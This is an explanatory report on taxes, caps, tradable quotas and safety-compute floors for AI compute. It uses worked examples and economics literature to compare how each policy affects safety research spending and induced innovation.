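# Taxes, caps and tradable quotas on AI compute: their effects on safety research and other innovation

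## Compute, safety research and the instruments compared

Compute is the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), supplied by chips, data centres and electricity. Engineers measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in chip-hours. AI models have become more capable in large part because developers have used more compute to build them, so a government that wants to slow or steer AI development can try to make compute more expensive or scarcer. It can tax compute, cap it, or issue a fixed number of permits that companies can trade. Each of these policies also affects how much compute a company uses to make its models safe, and which kinds of technical progress are worth funding.

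### What a laboratory does with its compute

A frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable models of the day, uses compute to run finished models for customers, to make models more powerful (capability research) and to make them less likely to cause serious harm (safety research). Safety research includes alignment research, the attempt to make models pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Safety researchers need compute because they have to run, and often retrain, the models they study.

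Laboratories have published little about how they divide their compute, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to disclose some details when it filed to sell shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use, though the split is partly the outlet's own estimate. A year earlier, up to 44% went to serving customers.

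Most research compute spending also goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to those runs and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They estimate that final runs took 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

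Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes compute allocation as one of its three measures. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one sample week in July, and about 12% in the part of the research that AI carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. If that week was typical, and if "research" means roughly the same thing in both disclosures, safety work used about 4% of all the company's compute.

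Head counts give a similar impression. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an outside estimate of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four laboratories. Three of the four said the estimate was too low, and Anthropic objected that its safety work is spread across all its key teams.

The policies are easier to compare using an imaginary laboratory that uses 100 units of compute: 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. This is close to Anthropic's split in early 2025, but with somewhat more for safety.

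### Why regulators look at compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than a model's other ingredients, data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. They give four reasons. Compute is detectable, since large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a government can keep out of someone's hands. It is quantifiable, so a company can report a number and an inspector can check it. And few firms supply it, because a handful of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

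Better algorithms and chips weaken controls on compute by letting developers do more with a given quantity. Some narrow models could be dangerous while needing little compute, and strict controls give people a reason to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build a separate supply chain.

Quantifiability also has a limit, because an inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter but can't tell from either what the chips were doing. Anthropic's filing, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, describes the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The same chip can serve customers and run safety experiments at different times of the day.

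### Why a laboratory may spend too little on safety

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than the one who causes it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) identifies many possible externalities of AI, from higher electricity bills near data centres to catastrophic risk. The textbook remedy is to tax the harmful activity, so that the company responsible counts the damage among its own costs.

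Safety research has the opposite problem, because much of its benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose that one more unit of safety compute costs a laboratory 1 and lowers the expected harm from its own models by 4. If the laboratory would bear only a fifth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the unit saves it 0.8, so it will not buy the unit. If rivals also read the published results and lower the expected harm from their models by another 2, the total benefit rises to 6, but the laboratory still saves only 0.8.

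The part of this argument about rivals is weaker than it looks, because capability findings leak too. Denain and Wu say they leak through publications, rumours and training on the output of a rival's model. If both kinds of finding leak equally, a laboratory has less reason to do any research, not just safety research. The incentive for safety research is weaker because the laboratory keeps the revenue from a more capable model, while most of the harm that safety work averts would have fallen on people outside the laboratory.

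The argument also applies to some kinds of safety work more than others. Businesses will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private, so laboratories have a commercial reason to work on both. The shortfall should be worst for work on rare and very large harms, because the damage could far exceed what a court could recover from the company.

So there can be too much of the risky activity, too little safety work for a given amount of it, or both. A policy can correct one of these failures without affecting the other.

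### Four policies, one laboratory

Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 on the market and the laboratory has a fixed budget for each use: 50 for capability, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Fixed budgets are a crude assumption, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

A **compute tax** is a charge on each unit of compute that a company uses or installs. It fixes the price and lets the quantity vary. A tax of 0.25 raises the price of a unit from 1 to 1.25, so the same money buys a fifth less. The laboratory then has 40 units for capability, 4 for safety and 36 for customers, and pays 20 in tax.

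A **compute cap** is a legal limit on the quantity of compute, for one developer or a whole industry, and it lets the cost vary. Under a cap of 80, the market price is still 1, but the laboratory would value one more unit at 1.25, which economists call the shadow price. If the laboratory cuts evenly, it ends up with the same 40, 4 and 36 as under the tax, but keeps the 20 it would have paid in tax. It doesn't have to cut evenly, though. Serving customers brings in money this month and safety research mostly does not, so a manager who has to cut 20 units might well take 3 of them from safety research, leaving it with 2. The same temptation exists under a tax.

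**Tradable compute quotas** are permits to use compute. The government fixes their total number, and developers can buy and sell them. Suppose two identical laboratories each use 80 of 160 permits, and a permit is worth 0.25. If the government auctions the permits, each laboratory pays it 20. If the government gives them away, each laboratory keeps the 20 but still has a reason to use less compute, because it could sell any permit it doesn't use.

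The quota fixes the industry's total compute, and the permit market determines how much each developer uses. Trade begins when the laboratories differ. Suppose the first laboratory has a budget of 100 and the rival has 125. The permit price rises to about 0.41, the first laboratory uses 71 units and the rival uses 89, and the total stays at 160. If each receives 80 free permits, the first laboratory sells nine to the rival.

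A **safety compute floor** requires a minimum share of a developer's compute to go to safety research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic gave a similar measure, reserving resources for safety work, as one of its examples when it discussed tracking compute to gauge the pace of AI development. A floor of 10% of all compute could raise the imaginary laboratory's safety work from 5 units to 10, with the extra 5 taken from its other uses. But a floor alone doesn't limit total compute, so a laboratory with money to spare could keep its 95 other units and buy more compute for safety until it complies, which would raise its total to nearly 106. A floor of 10% of *research* compute would require only half a unit more than the laboratory already uses for safety.

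The table compares the cases, assuming that cuts are even, that the quotas apply to two identical laboratories, and that the laboratory meets the floor by buying more compute.

| Policy | Capability | Safety | Customers | Total | Safety share | Paid to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100 | 5% | 0 |
| Tax of 0.25 on all compute | 40 | 4 | 36 | 80 | 5% | 20 |
| Tax of 0.25, safety exempt | 40 | 5 | 36 | 81 | 6.2% | 19 |
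| Cap of 80 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 80 | 5% | 0 |
| Auctioned quotas | 40 | 4 | 36 | 80 | 5% | 20 |
| Free quotas | 40 | 4 | 36 | 80 | 5% | 0 |
| Safety floor of 10% | 50 | 10.6 | 45 | 105.6 | 10% | 0 |

The plain tax, the cap and the quotas all cut total compute by a fifth without raising the share that goes to safety, so the laboratory does less safety research than before. The public is then safer only if the drop in risky activity outweighs the lost safety work. The floor doubles the safety share and, if anything, raises total compute.

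The table leaves out the direction of innovation, meaning the kind of progress a policy makes profitable. Expensive compute rewards methods that get more capability from each unit. If researchers at the laboratory with a cap of 80 find a way to get 25% more from every chip, its effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) returns to 100, and the cap stops restraining capability until somebody tightens it. The same pressure could produce safety methods that need less compute.

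### What the charge falls on

A tax on all compute also taxes safety research. The table's third row exempts safety compute, which still costs 1 while capability compute costs 1.25. Under the fixed budgets assumed here, the laboratory keeps its 5 units of safety work. A laboratory that responded to relative prices would shift spending toward safety and do more than 5 units.

Somebody has to decide what counts as safety, and the laboratory gains by relabelling capability work. Each relabelled unit saves it 0.25 in tax, so relabelling 10 units saves 2.5 without changing the research. A safety floor creates the same incentive. Classifying the work is hard even for a company trying to be honest. Anthropic needed a special rule for work that served both safety and capabilities, and it chose a strict one when no money depended on the answer. A company facing a tax bill would presumably choose a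 more generous rule.

Governments can avoid the question by taxing something easier to observe, but each choice of tax base affects behaviour differently. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on data-centre electricity, computer equipment, AI chips, cloud computing and tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Suppose a 25% token tax applies only to what the laboratory sells. Customer compute drops to 36, research stays at 55, and capability research rises from 50% of the laboratory's compute to 55%, the opposite of what a government worried about ever more powerful models would want. A tax on final training runs would miss most research compute, on Denain and Wu's estimates.

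Faivre and Cen similarly argue that a tax on the electricity a data centre uses rewards efficient training, while a tax on the capacity it reserves rewards steady demand. They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate AI from other computing. Even the unit of account is open to dispute. A tax column that Leahey (2026) quotes points out that one US Senate bill prices "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data, which measures the size of a file and not the work a chip does.

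Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A tax on every AI chip would therefore fall largely on companies other than the laboratories that worry safety researchers. That may suit the tax's supporters, since safety is not the usual argument for it. Business Report lists their aims as offsetting job losses, slowing automation and raising revenue. It also reports the objection that the tax would stifle innovation or raise costs for businesses that use AI.

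### Thresholds, and the law in late 2026

Some laws already regulate AI models according to the compute used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. This threshold adds some cost for developers who cross it and gives them a reason to stay just below it, but it doesn't tax each extra unit of compute or cap the total.

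News coverage up to December 2026 reports no tax in force on AI compute as such. The closest measure is in Virginia, where lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. It applies whether or not the electricity is used for AI. US federal plans were less advanced. On 26 November, the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) still described Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on data-centre services as a discussion draft.

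No legal cap on a developer's compute, or tradable quota for it, is widely known either. Some may exist, because states and cities pass many small levies and limits that attract little attention, and only a search of statutes could rule them out. The better-known restrictions apply to where data centres are built and who can buy chips. US export controls keep advanced chips from some countries, and Akin cites a count in which American voters favoured limits on data-centre development in 52 of 53 local measures. Under such local limits, a laboratory that cannot build in one county can still rent chips in another.

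## Taxes against caps when technology is fixed

If a government knew how much each unit of compute was worth to each laboratory and how much harm it did, it could get the same result from a tax or a cap. Governments know neither, and the choice between the two depends on what they don't know. The simplest comparisons hold technology fixed, so that a unit of compute yields the same capability before and after the policy.

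### Two laboratories and a known harm

The cost of a policy depends on what the lost compute was worth. Suppose one laboratory's first unit of compute is worth $100 more than it costs, and this margin falls by $1 with each further unit. The laboratory stops buying at 100 units, where the margin reaches zero. At a second, larger laboratory, the margin starts at $140 and falls at the same rate, so that laboratory stops at 140 units. If each unit does $40 of harm to outsiders, the best outcome is for both laboratories to stop where the margin is $40, which is at 60 units for the first and 100 for the second.

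A tax of $40 per unit achieves this, because neither laboratory will use a unit whose margin is below $40. Caps of 60 and 100 units have the same effect and leave each laboratory with a shadow price of $40. The only difference is that the tax moves $6,400 from the laboratories to the government. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), describes this as a formal identity between the two instruments under complete knowledge. He also argues that, in principle, the government needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, contrary to the common claim that taxes require less.

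Now suppose the government wants a total of 160 units but can't tell the laboratories apart, so it caps each at 80. The first laboratory gives up 20 units and loses $200, while the second gives up 60 and loses $1,800. The tax reaches the same total but each laboratory loses $800, so their combined loss is $1,600 instead of $2,000.

Tradable quotas recover the difference. If each laboratory receives 80 permits, the first sells 20 to the second at $40 each, or $800 in total. That compute was worth $600 to the seller and is worth $1,000 to the buyer, so each gains $200. The government doesn't need to know which laboratory values compute more. Weitzman credits this idea to the economist J. H. Dales, who proposed a market in a fixed supply of pollution rights.

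The case for trading assumes that a unit of compute is equally harmful wherever it is used. In the example, trade raises the larger laboratory from 80 units to 100. If the danger comes from the scale of the biggest single developer, the trade increases it even though total compute hasn't changed. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* gives a general version of this objection, which is that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

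### When the value of compute is uncertain

In practice, a government sets its policy before it knows how much the laboratories value compute, and it may never find out. Pizer explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* that a tax then leaves the quantity uncertain, while a permit scheme leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman worked out which uncertainty does more damage.

He wrote about a good that the public wants more of, such as clean air. For a harmful activity such as heavy compute use, the result needs three quantities. Let *b* be the rate at which the private value of one more unit falls as a laboratory uses more, and *h* the rate at which the harm from one more unit rises. Let *v* be the variance of the surprise in the private value, meaning the average squared error in the government's estimate. The expected advantage of the best tax over the best cap is then

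*v*(*b* − *h*) / (2*b*²).

The tax is better when *b* is larger than *h*, and the cap is better when *h* is larger.

Suppose *b* = 2 and the surprise is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so that *v* = 4. The government expects that when the laboratory uses 10 units, one more unit would have a private value of 10 and do harm of 10. It can therefore set either a cap of 10 units or a tax of 10 per unit. The laboratory uses 10 units under the cap whatever the surprise, but under the tax it uses 11 after a good surprise and 9 after a bad one. The table compares the private value of the unit added or given up under the tax with the harm that unit does.

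| Harm slope *h* | Surprise | Use under the tax | Value of that unit | Harm from that unit | Tax's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 11 | 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −2 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +2 | 11 | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | −1 |

With *h* = 1, the laboratory's response is useful because it uses more compute when compute is valuable and less when it isn't, while the harm barely changes. With *h* = 4, the eleventh unit does more damage than it is worth, and the laboratory gives up a tenth unit that was worth having. The formula gives the same values, 0.5 and −1.

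Uncertainty about the overall level of harm doesn't appear in the formula, because neither instrument responds to it. But it does affect the comparison if compute tends to be more dangerous when it is more valuable. Weitzman covers this case in a footnote, but for AI it may matter more than the main result, because a discovery that makes large training runs more profitable could easily make the resulting models more dangerous too. In the first half of the table, suppose that a surprise of +2 in value also raises the harm of each unit by 0.5, and a surprise of −2 lowers it by 0.5. The tax's advantage of 0.5 then disappears. If the link is any stronger, the cap does better, because the tax lets compute expand when it is most harmful.

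According to another of Weitzman's extensions, uncertainty about how strongly laboratories would respond to a tax also favours the cap. That uncertainty is considerable because no compute tax is yet in force.

The number of laboratories also matters. If four quarter-size laboratories replace the single one, each with its own independent surprise, and harm stays steep (*h* = 4), the tax beats fixed individual caps that can't be traded by 0.5. This is because the tax moves compute to the laboratories that turn out to value it most, and their surprises partly cancel in the total. Tradable quotas move compute in the same way and also hold the total steady, so they beat the tax by 0.25. This example probably overstates the benefits of both the tax and trading. Laboratories use similar chips and methods and learn of each other's findings, so they are likely to be surprised together. If they all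 receive the same surprise, there is nothing to trade and the tax is again worse than a cap by 1.

Weitzman's formula works only if the surprises are small enough for straight lines to describe value and harm near the target, and if the laboratory knows its own surprise and acts on it. The policy must also stay in place for a while, because a government that could continually reset its tax or cap would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

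### Threshold or stock

The argument for a cap on AI compute usually starts from a danger threshold. If models become able to do catastrophic damage at some scale, the harm from one more unit of compute jumps from modest to enormous there, which makes *h* very large. Weitzman's example of such a kink is the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) likewise treats steep marginal harm as a sign of a dangerous threshold, which a limit on quantity enforces efficiently.

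The usual reply, from climate economics, is that greenhouse gases do harm through the stock built up over decades, to which one year's emissions add little. Within a single year the harm per tonne is therefore almost constant, *h* is close to zero, and a tax does better. Newell and Pizer estimate that a tax's advantage for climate policy is almost five times the whole gain from a quantity limit. Karp and Hoel (1998), in *Taxes Versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, find that Weitzman's comparison of slopes also applies to harm from a stock. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, assume that the government also doesn't know the slope of firms' costs, and find that taxes still do better using figures for greenhouse gases.

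Some harm from AI could plausibly build up in this way, because chips stay in use for years and nobody can recall a model once its files have been published. But Newell and Pizer's general preference for taxes has conditions, and compute seems to fail at least one. They find that taxes are better than caps whenever the best policy cuts the activity by less than about 40%, unless the existing stock is less than twenty times the annual flow, or benefits and costs diverge by more than 10% a year.

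Simple arithmetic can check the first exception. If annual additions grow at a steady rate and nothing wears out, the stock inherited from earlier years equals one year's additions divided by the growth rate. At 5% growth a year, the stock is twenty times that year's additions. If additions double every year, the two are equal. AI compute has grown far faster than 5% a year, and chips do wear out, so each year's additions are large compared with the existing stock. The fact that harm builds up is therefore not enough to show that a tax is better than a cap, and somebody has to estimate the slopes to find out which is better.

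The shortcut is even less reliable when cost surprises last, and Newell and Pizer list the correlation of these surprises over time among the adjustments their model needs. If a new use for compute permanently makes it more valuable, a fixed tax lets in extra compute every year. As this extra compute accumulates, harm that looked flat over one year may not be flat over ten. Gerlagh and Heijmans (2021) note in *Regulating Stock Externalities* that the ranking of instruments may reverse depending on whether a harm is treated as a stock or a flow.

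The threshold argument has its own weakness, which is that nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose that crossing it costs 1,000, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units of compute. Each unit in that range then has a 1% chance of being the one that crosses it, so the expected harm is 10 per unit all the way along. The expected harm curve is completely flat, and a tax of 10 is the better instrument. If the government could narrow the range to between 100 and 110 units, the expected harm would jump from nothing to 100 per unit at the 100th, and a cap just below that point would be clearly better. So the case for a cap depends on having a fairly good idea of where the danger begins, as well as on believing that a danger exists. (The calculation also assumes that the government is willing to average over a catastrophe, and some would refuse.)

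Compute as a whole probably fits neither description. Some harms, such as strain on the electricity grid, rise fairly smoothly with use, which suits a tax. A dangerous capability would emerge at a threshold, but that threshold would be in the scale of a single developer's training, and an industry-wide cap is a poor way to limit that. Other harms have little to do with the amount of compute. Faivre and Cen doubt that a tax is the right tool when AI violates people's rights, such as by discriminating against them or exposing private information.

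Weitzman allows for different instruments in different places, such as a quota for the fish in a large lake and a price for the fish in a small pond, where the costs of catching them behave differently. The equivalent for AI would be a hard limit on the largest training runs and a tax on the rest.

### Caps with a price ceiling

A government can also combine a tax and a cap on the same compute. The best-known hybrid is a cap with a price ceiling, under which the government issues a fixed number of permits but sells extra ones to anyone at a set price. This works like a cap while the market price of permits is below the ceiling, and like a tax once it reaches the ceiling. Newell and Pizer cite Roberts and Spence (1976) as finding that hybrids can outperform either pure instrument, but add that governments rarely, if ever, used them at the time.

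In the steep-harm example with a cap of 10, a good surprise pushes the permit price to 12, while the harm from one more unit is still only 10, so a little more compute would be worth having. With a price ceiling of 11.33, the laboratory buys an extra third of a unit, which brings value and harm at the margin into balance and yields a gain of 0.33 over the plain cap. A price floor of 8.67, at which the government buys permits back, yields the same gain after a bad surprise. With both the ceiling and the floor, the hybrid is better than the cap by 0.33 and the tax by 1.33. It reaches the ideal outcome only because the example has just two possible surprises. With more of them, a ceiling and a floor would still help, but less precisely.

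A price ceiling on permits is a bad idea if the cap marks a real danger threshold. The permit price will hit the ceiling when laboratories most want to expand, and unlimited extra permits would then let them exceed the cap. Regulators could address this problem by limiting the number of extra permits, or by taxing compute below the cap and allowing no exceptions above it.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the harm

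Developers have their own opinions about the danger of AI, and they may be more optimistic than the public. The analysis so far has left this out by assuming that the government estimates the harm and the laboratory ignores it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines how developers' opinions affect taxes. In its model, a single developer decides how many people may use a new AI system in each of two periods, and harm to outsiders rises with the number of users. A limited release in the first period, called beta testing, can reveal how harmful the system is before the developer decides on a full release. One of the paper's examples is Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

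A tax equal to the harm actually done works perfectly if the developer and the public hold the same beliefs about the risk, but it fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose that a release earns 5 and the public believes it has a 10% chance of doing harm of 100. The expected harm is then 10, twice the gain. A developer that puts the chance at 2% expects a tax bill of 2 and goes ahead. Limited liability makes this worse, because a developer will ignore any part of the bill that it could never pay.

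The government could instead charge developers for the harm it expects, but a developer's beliefs would still affect how widely it tests. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it values the test more than the public does and runs it on too many people. A tax could correct for this if the government knew what each developer believed. If the government has to ask, developers gain by pretending to be more worried than they are, since that lowers their tax. A single rate set for the average developer leaves some testing too much and others too little.

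A cap avoids this problem. The government limits the number of test users, looks at the results, and then approves a full release or orders a withdrawal. Developers who would have gone further stop at the cap whatever they believe, and this produces the best outcome in the model.

This argument against taxes is weaker than it first appears. The taxes that fail are constant charges per user, and Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax that jumps suddenly, confiscating the developer's revenue if it strays from the efficient choice, would work as well as the limit. They also say that charging for actual harm performs well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and liability can be enforced. The conclusion has also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2023 version, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo found regulatory approval or mandatory testing insufficient,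 and recommended mandatory testing combined with liability.

In the model, regulation also applies to users. A tax would work better on compute, because the government would set it at its own estimate of the harm and an optimistic developer couldn't expect a smaller bill. The testing problem would remain, because such a developer would still put too much compute into early versions that it expected to turn out well.

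### A limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a government should do when it doesn't know what a developer knows or how much the developer cares about harm from the technology. In their model, the developer can raise the level of the technology over time but can't lower it. The technology is either good or bad for society, and everyone learns which by scaling it up and by waiting. People learn quickly by scaling up but risk irreversible harm, while waiting delays any benefits.

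The policy they favour is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the government works out how far it would develop the technology if the choice were its own, given what it knows, and forbids the developer to go further. The limit changes as evidence arrives, and the developer pays nothing while it stays below the limit.

Their first theorem is that no other policy in the model, including taxes, offers a better worst-case guarantee. The argument assumes that the developer knows at least as much as the government and cares more about the gains than about the harms. If the developer goes up to the limit, society gets what it would have had with the government in charge. If the developer stops short, it must know something bad about going further. For example, if a further step would make society either gain 10 or lose 10, and the developer either gain 10 or lose 2, the developer holds back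 only if it thinks the bad outcome is more than 83% likely. Society would want to hold back at anything over 50%, so whenever the developer holds back, that is also better for society. No policy can guarantee more than the government could achieve on its own, because the developer may know nothing extra.

According to the second theorem, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the government would never later have reason to replace. This matters because a developer who expects the rules to change may rush or stall to influence them.

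Both results concern the worst case, so a tax might still do better on average if the government had a reasonable idea of what developers know and want. The results also assume a single developer with no rivals, and they don't imply that a limit should be tight. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, and that the world may still be some distance from needing any policy.

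Taxes can adapt too. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise, because a fixed tax does badly if it is based on the wrong guess about whether AI replaces or complements workers. Governments already measure wages, but a tax that adjusted to catastrophic risk would need a comparable measure, and there may be no visible damage to track until it is too late. An adaptive limit has much the same problem, since it works only as well as the evidence used to adjust it.

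Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include the idea that slower development gives safety research more time. In this version, a bad technology can turn good at some rate, which may be lower at higher levels of the technology, and the speed limit keeps both of its properties. But safety progress depends only on the date and the level of the technology. The developer can't speed it up by spending more on safety research, so the model can't show whether a limit would lead a laboratory to do more or less of that research.

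Their limit also differs from a cap on compute because it applies to the level of the technology itself. The two are equivalent only while methods do not improve. If researchers learn to get 25% more out of every chip, a government that wants to keep the technology at its current level has to cut a compute cap from 80 units to 64.

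## How the ranking changes when technology responds to policy

A policy that makes compute scarce changes how much companies gain from finding ways to get more out of each chip. Economists use the term induced innovation for technical progress whose amount or direction depends on the prices and limits a policy creates. Most of the theory is about pollution, where firms pay to cut emissions and inventions make the cuts cheaper. The theory applies only partly to compute, because a better training method, unlike a better chimney filter, may not reduce harm.

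### One invention under three policies

Suppose cutting emissions by *a* units costs a firm *ca*²/2, so the marginal cost (the cost of cutting one more unit) is *ca*. The value of *c* is 2 with existing equipment and 1 with a new device.

In three hypothetical countries, each firm currently cuts its emissions by 10 units. The first country taxes emissions at 20 per unit, and firms stop at 10 because cutting further would cost more than paying the tax. The second requires every firm to cut 10. The third issues tradable permits for all but 10 units of each firm's emissions, and a permit trades at 20.

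Under the requirement, the device lowers the firm's cost from 100 to 50, so the firm gains 50. Under the tax, the firm saves the same 50. It also cuts another 10 units at a cost of 150, which saves 200 in tax, so its total gain is 100.

With permits, a firm's gain from adopting the device depends on how many other firms have adopted it. The first adopter still faces a price of 20, so it gains 100, just as it would under the tax. But each adopter has permits to spare, which lowers the price to 10 by the time every firm has the device. At that price, the last firm to adopt would pay 75 with its old equipment, spending 25 to cut 5 units and 50 on permits for the other 5. With the device it would cut 10 units for 50, so it gains only 25.

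These numbers matter once the device costs something. If it costs 64, every firm buys it under the tax and none does under the requirement. Under permits, a quarter of the firms buy it, by which point the permit price has fallen to 16 and the rest no longer want it. If the device costs 36, all firms buy it under both the tax and the requirement, but only two-thirds do under permits. The tax therefore produces at least as much adoption as either alternative in both cases, while permits produce more than the requirement at the higher cost and less at the lower one.

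### Why the early rankings disagree

Economists have ranked these policies in incompatible ways, mostly because they measured different things. Early studies of a single polluter, such as Downing and White's *Innovation in Pollution Control* (1986), generally found that taxes and permits encourage more innovation than performance standards or orders to install a particular technology, according to Fischer, Parry and Pizer's *Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous* (1998). The example gives the same ranking when only one firm has the device, because that firm gains 100 under the tax or permits and 50 under the requirement.

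*Firm Incentives to Promote Technological Change in Pollution Control* (Milliman and Prince, 1989) considers a whole industry and ranks auctioned permits first, then taxes, with free permits and standards last. Suppose each firm in the example would emit 30 units without regulation, so that it needs 20 permits. Once all firms have the device, each firm under auctioned permits saves 50 on cutting emissions and another 200 because each permit costs 10 instead of 20. This total of 250 compares with 100 under the tax and 50 under free permits or the requirement, which matches the paper's ranking.

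Requate and Unold objected to this reasoning in *Environmental policy incentives to adopt advanced abatement technology* (2003). Most of the 250 comes from the lower permit price, which benefits a small firm whether or not it adopts the device. A firm deciding whether to buy will therefore count only the gain from its own purchase, which is 25 for the last firm. In *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (2005), Requate explains that, for the same reason, a small firm's decision doesn't depend on whether it bought its permits or received them free, because the value of the permits it holds falls when other firms adopt, regardless of its own choice.

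On this view, if the government fixes its policy without foreseeing the invention, taxes give firms the strongest incentive to adopt it. Either permits or standards can give the weakest, as in the example. But the incentive from taxes can be too strong. *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology* (Requate and Unold, 2001) examines firms that differ from one another and finds that if the government commits to a policy before the technology exists, firms invest too much under taxes and too little under permits. If the government knows about the technology in advance, it can get the right amount of investment.

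### What the inventor can collect

Somebody also has to invent the device, and the inventor's reward depends on what other firms will pay for it. Fischer and colleagues (2003) model invention and adoption together. In their model, one firm in an industry of identical polluters decides how much to spend on research. It patents the result and charges the others for a licence, but they can instead use an imitation that gives them part of the improvement. The licence fee therefore can't exceed the advantage of the real device over the imitation.

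In the example, suppose an imperfect imitation would lower *c* from 2 to 1.25. Under the tax, imitating is worth 60 to a firm and the real device is worth 100, so the inventor can charge 40. Under permits, the permit price has fallen to 10, so imitating is worth 15 and the real device 25, and the inventor can charge 10. The table adds up the inventor's licence fees and its own savings.

| Firms | Imitation | Tax | Auctioned permits | Free permits |
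|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 10,000 | 2,725 | 2,525 |
| 100 | Imperfect | 4,060 | 1,240 | 1,040 |
| 100 | Perfect | 100 | 250 | 50 |
| 3 | Imperfect | 180 | 270 | 70 |

When an industry has many firms and the patent is strong, an inventor earns far more under a tax than under permits, because each licensee cuts more emissions and so has more use for the invention. If everyone can copy the invention, the inventor earns no licence fees and gains only from its own savings. These savings are largest under auctioned permits, because the invention lowers the price of the permits the inventor has to buy. Auctioned permits also reward the inventor most when the industry has only three firms, because there are few licences to sell.

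**Imitation** has a similar effect in the simulations that Fischer and colleagues ran with 100 firms. With no imitation, both kinds of permit produced less than 60% as much innovation as the tax. Auctioned permits produced the most innovation once an imitation gave firms more than about 70% of the improvement. Above about 73%, they were also the better policy overall, though only by a small margin.

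How much the choice of policy matters depends on the cost of innovation. In the low-imitation case, when research was cheap, innovation under the tax lowered the cost of cutting emissions by nearly 35%, and the benefit to society was twice as large as under permits. When research was expensive, costs fell by less than 3% under every policy, and the choice between them hardly mattered. With easy imitation, however, auctioned permits kept a lead of 20% even when research was expensive.

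**The slope of environmental benefits** is how quickly further cuts become less valuable. In the example of the device that costs 64, if every unit of emissions does harm of 20, each firm's extra 10 units of cuts under the tax are worth 200 to society. They raise the firm's cutting cost from 100 to 200, so with the device's cost of 64 subtracted, society gains 36 per firm. Under permits it gains 4. If instead the eleventh unit cut is worth about 20 and each further unit is worth 2 less than the one before, the extra cuts are worth only 100. That just covers the extra cost of cutting, so society loses the 64 that each firm paid for the device, while permits still yield a gain of 4.

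This resembles Weitzman's result, as Fischer and colleagues point out. An invention acts like one of his cost surprises, except that it is deliberate. The tax can perform very badly when benefits fall steeply. In two of the simulated cases with cheap research and little imitation, it induced more than two and a half times the ideal amount of innovation and left society worse off than if there had been no innovation.

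**The number of firms** matters because a firm that buys a large share of the permits gains a lot from innovation that lowers their price. In every simulation with few firms and small initial cuts, auctioned permits produced more than four times the ideal amount of innovation, which was worse for society than no innovation at all.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that no instrument is best in general, because each ranks first under some conditions. Even free permits do so when imitation is easy, research is cheap, the benefit of each further cut falls steeply, there are few firms and the initial cuts are large. The model leaves out differences between firms and uncertainty about whether research will succeed, and adding them would be unlikely to produce a clearer ranking.

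Another assumption, that the inventor is also a polluter, often fails in pollution control. Requate cites figures from Lanjouw and Mody showing that the machinery industry developed 81% of innovations for cleaning up air emissions but used only 5% of them. An outside inventor has no permits to buy, so auctioned and free permits give it the same reward.

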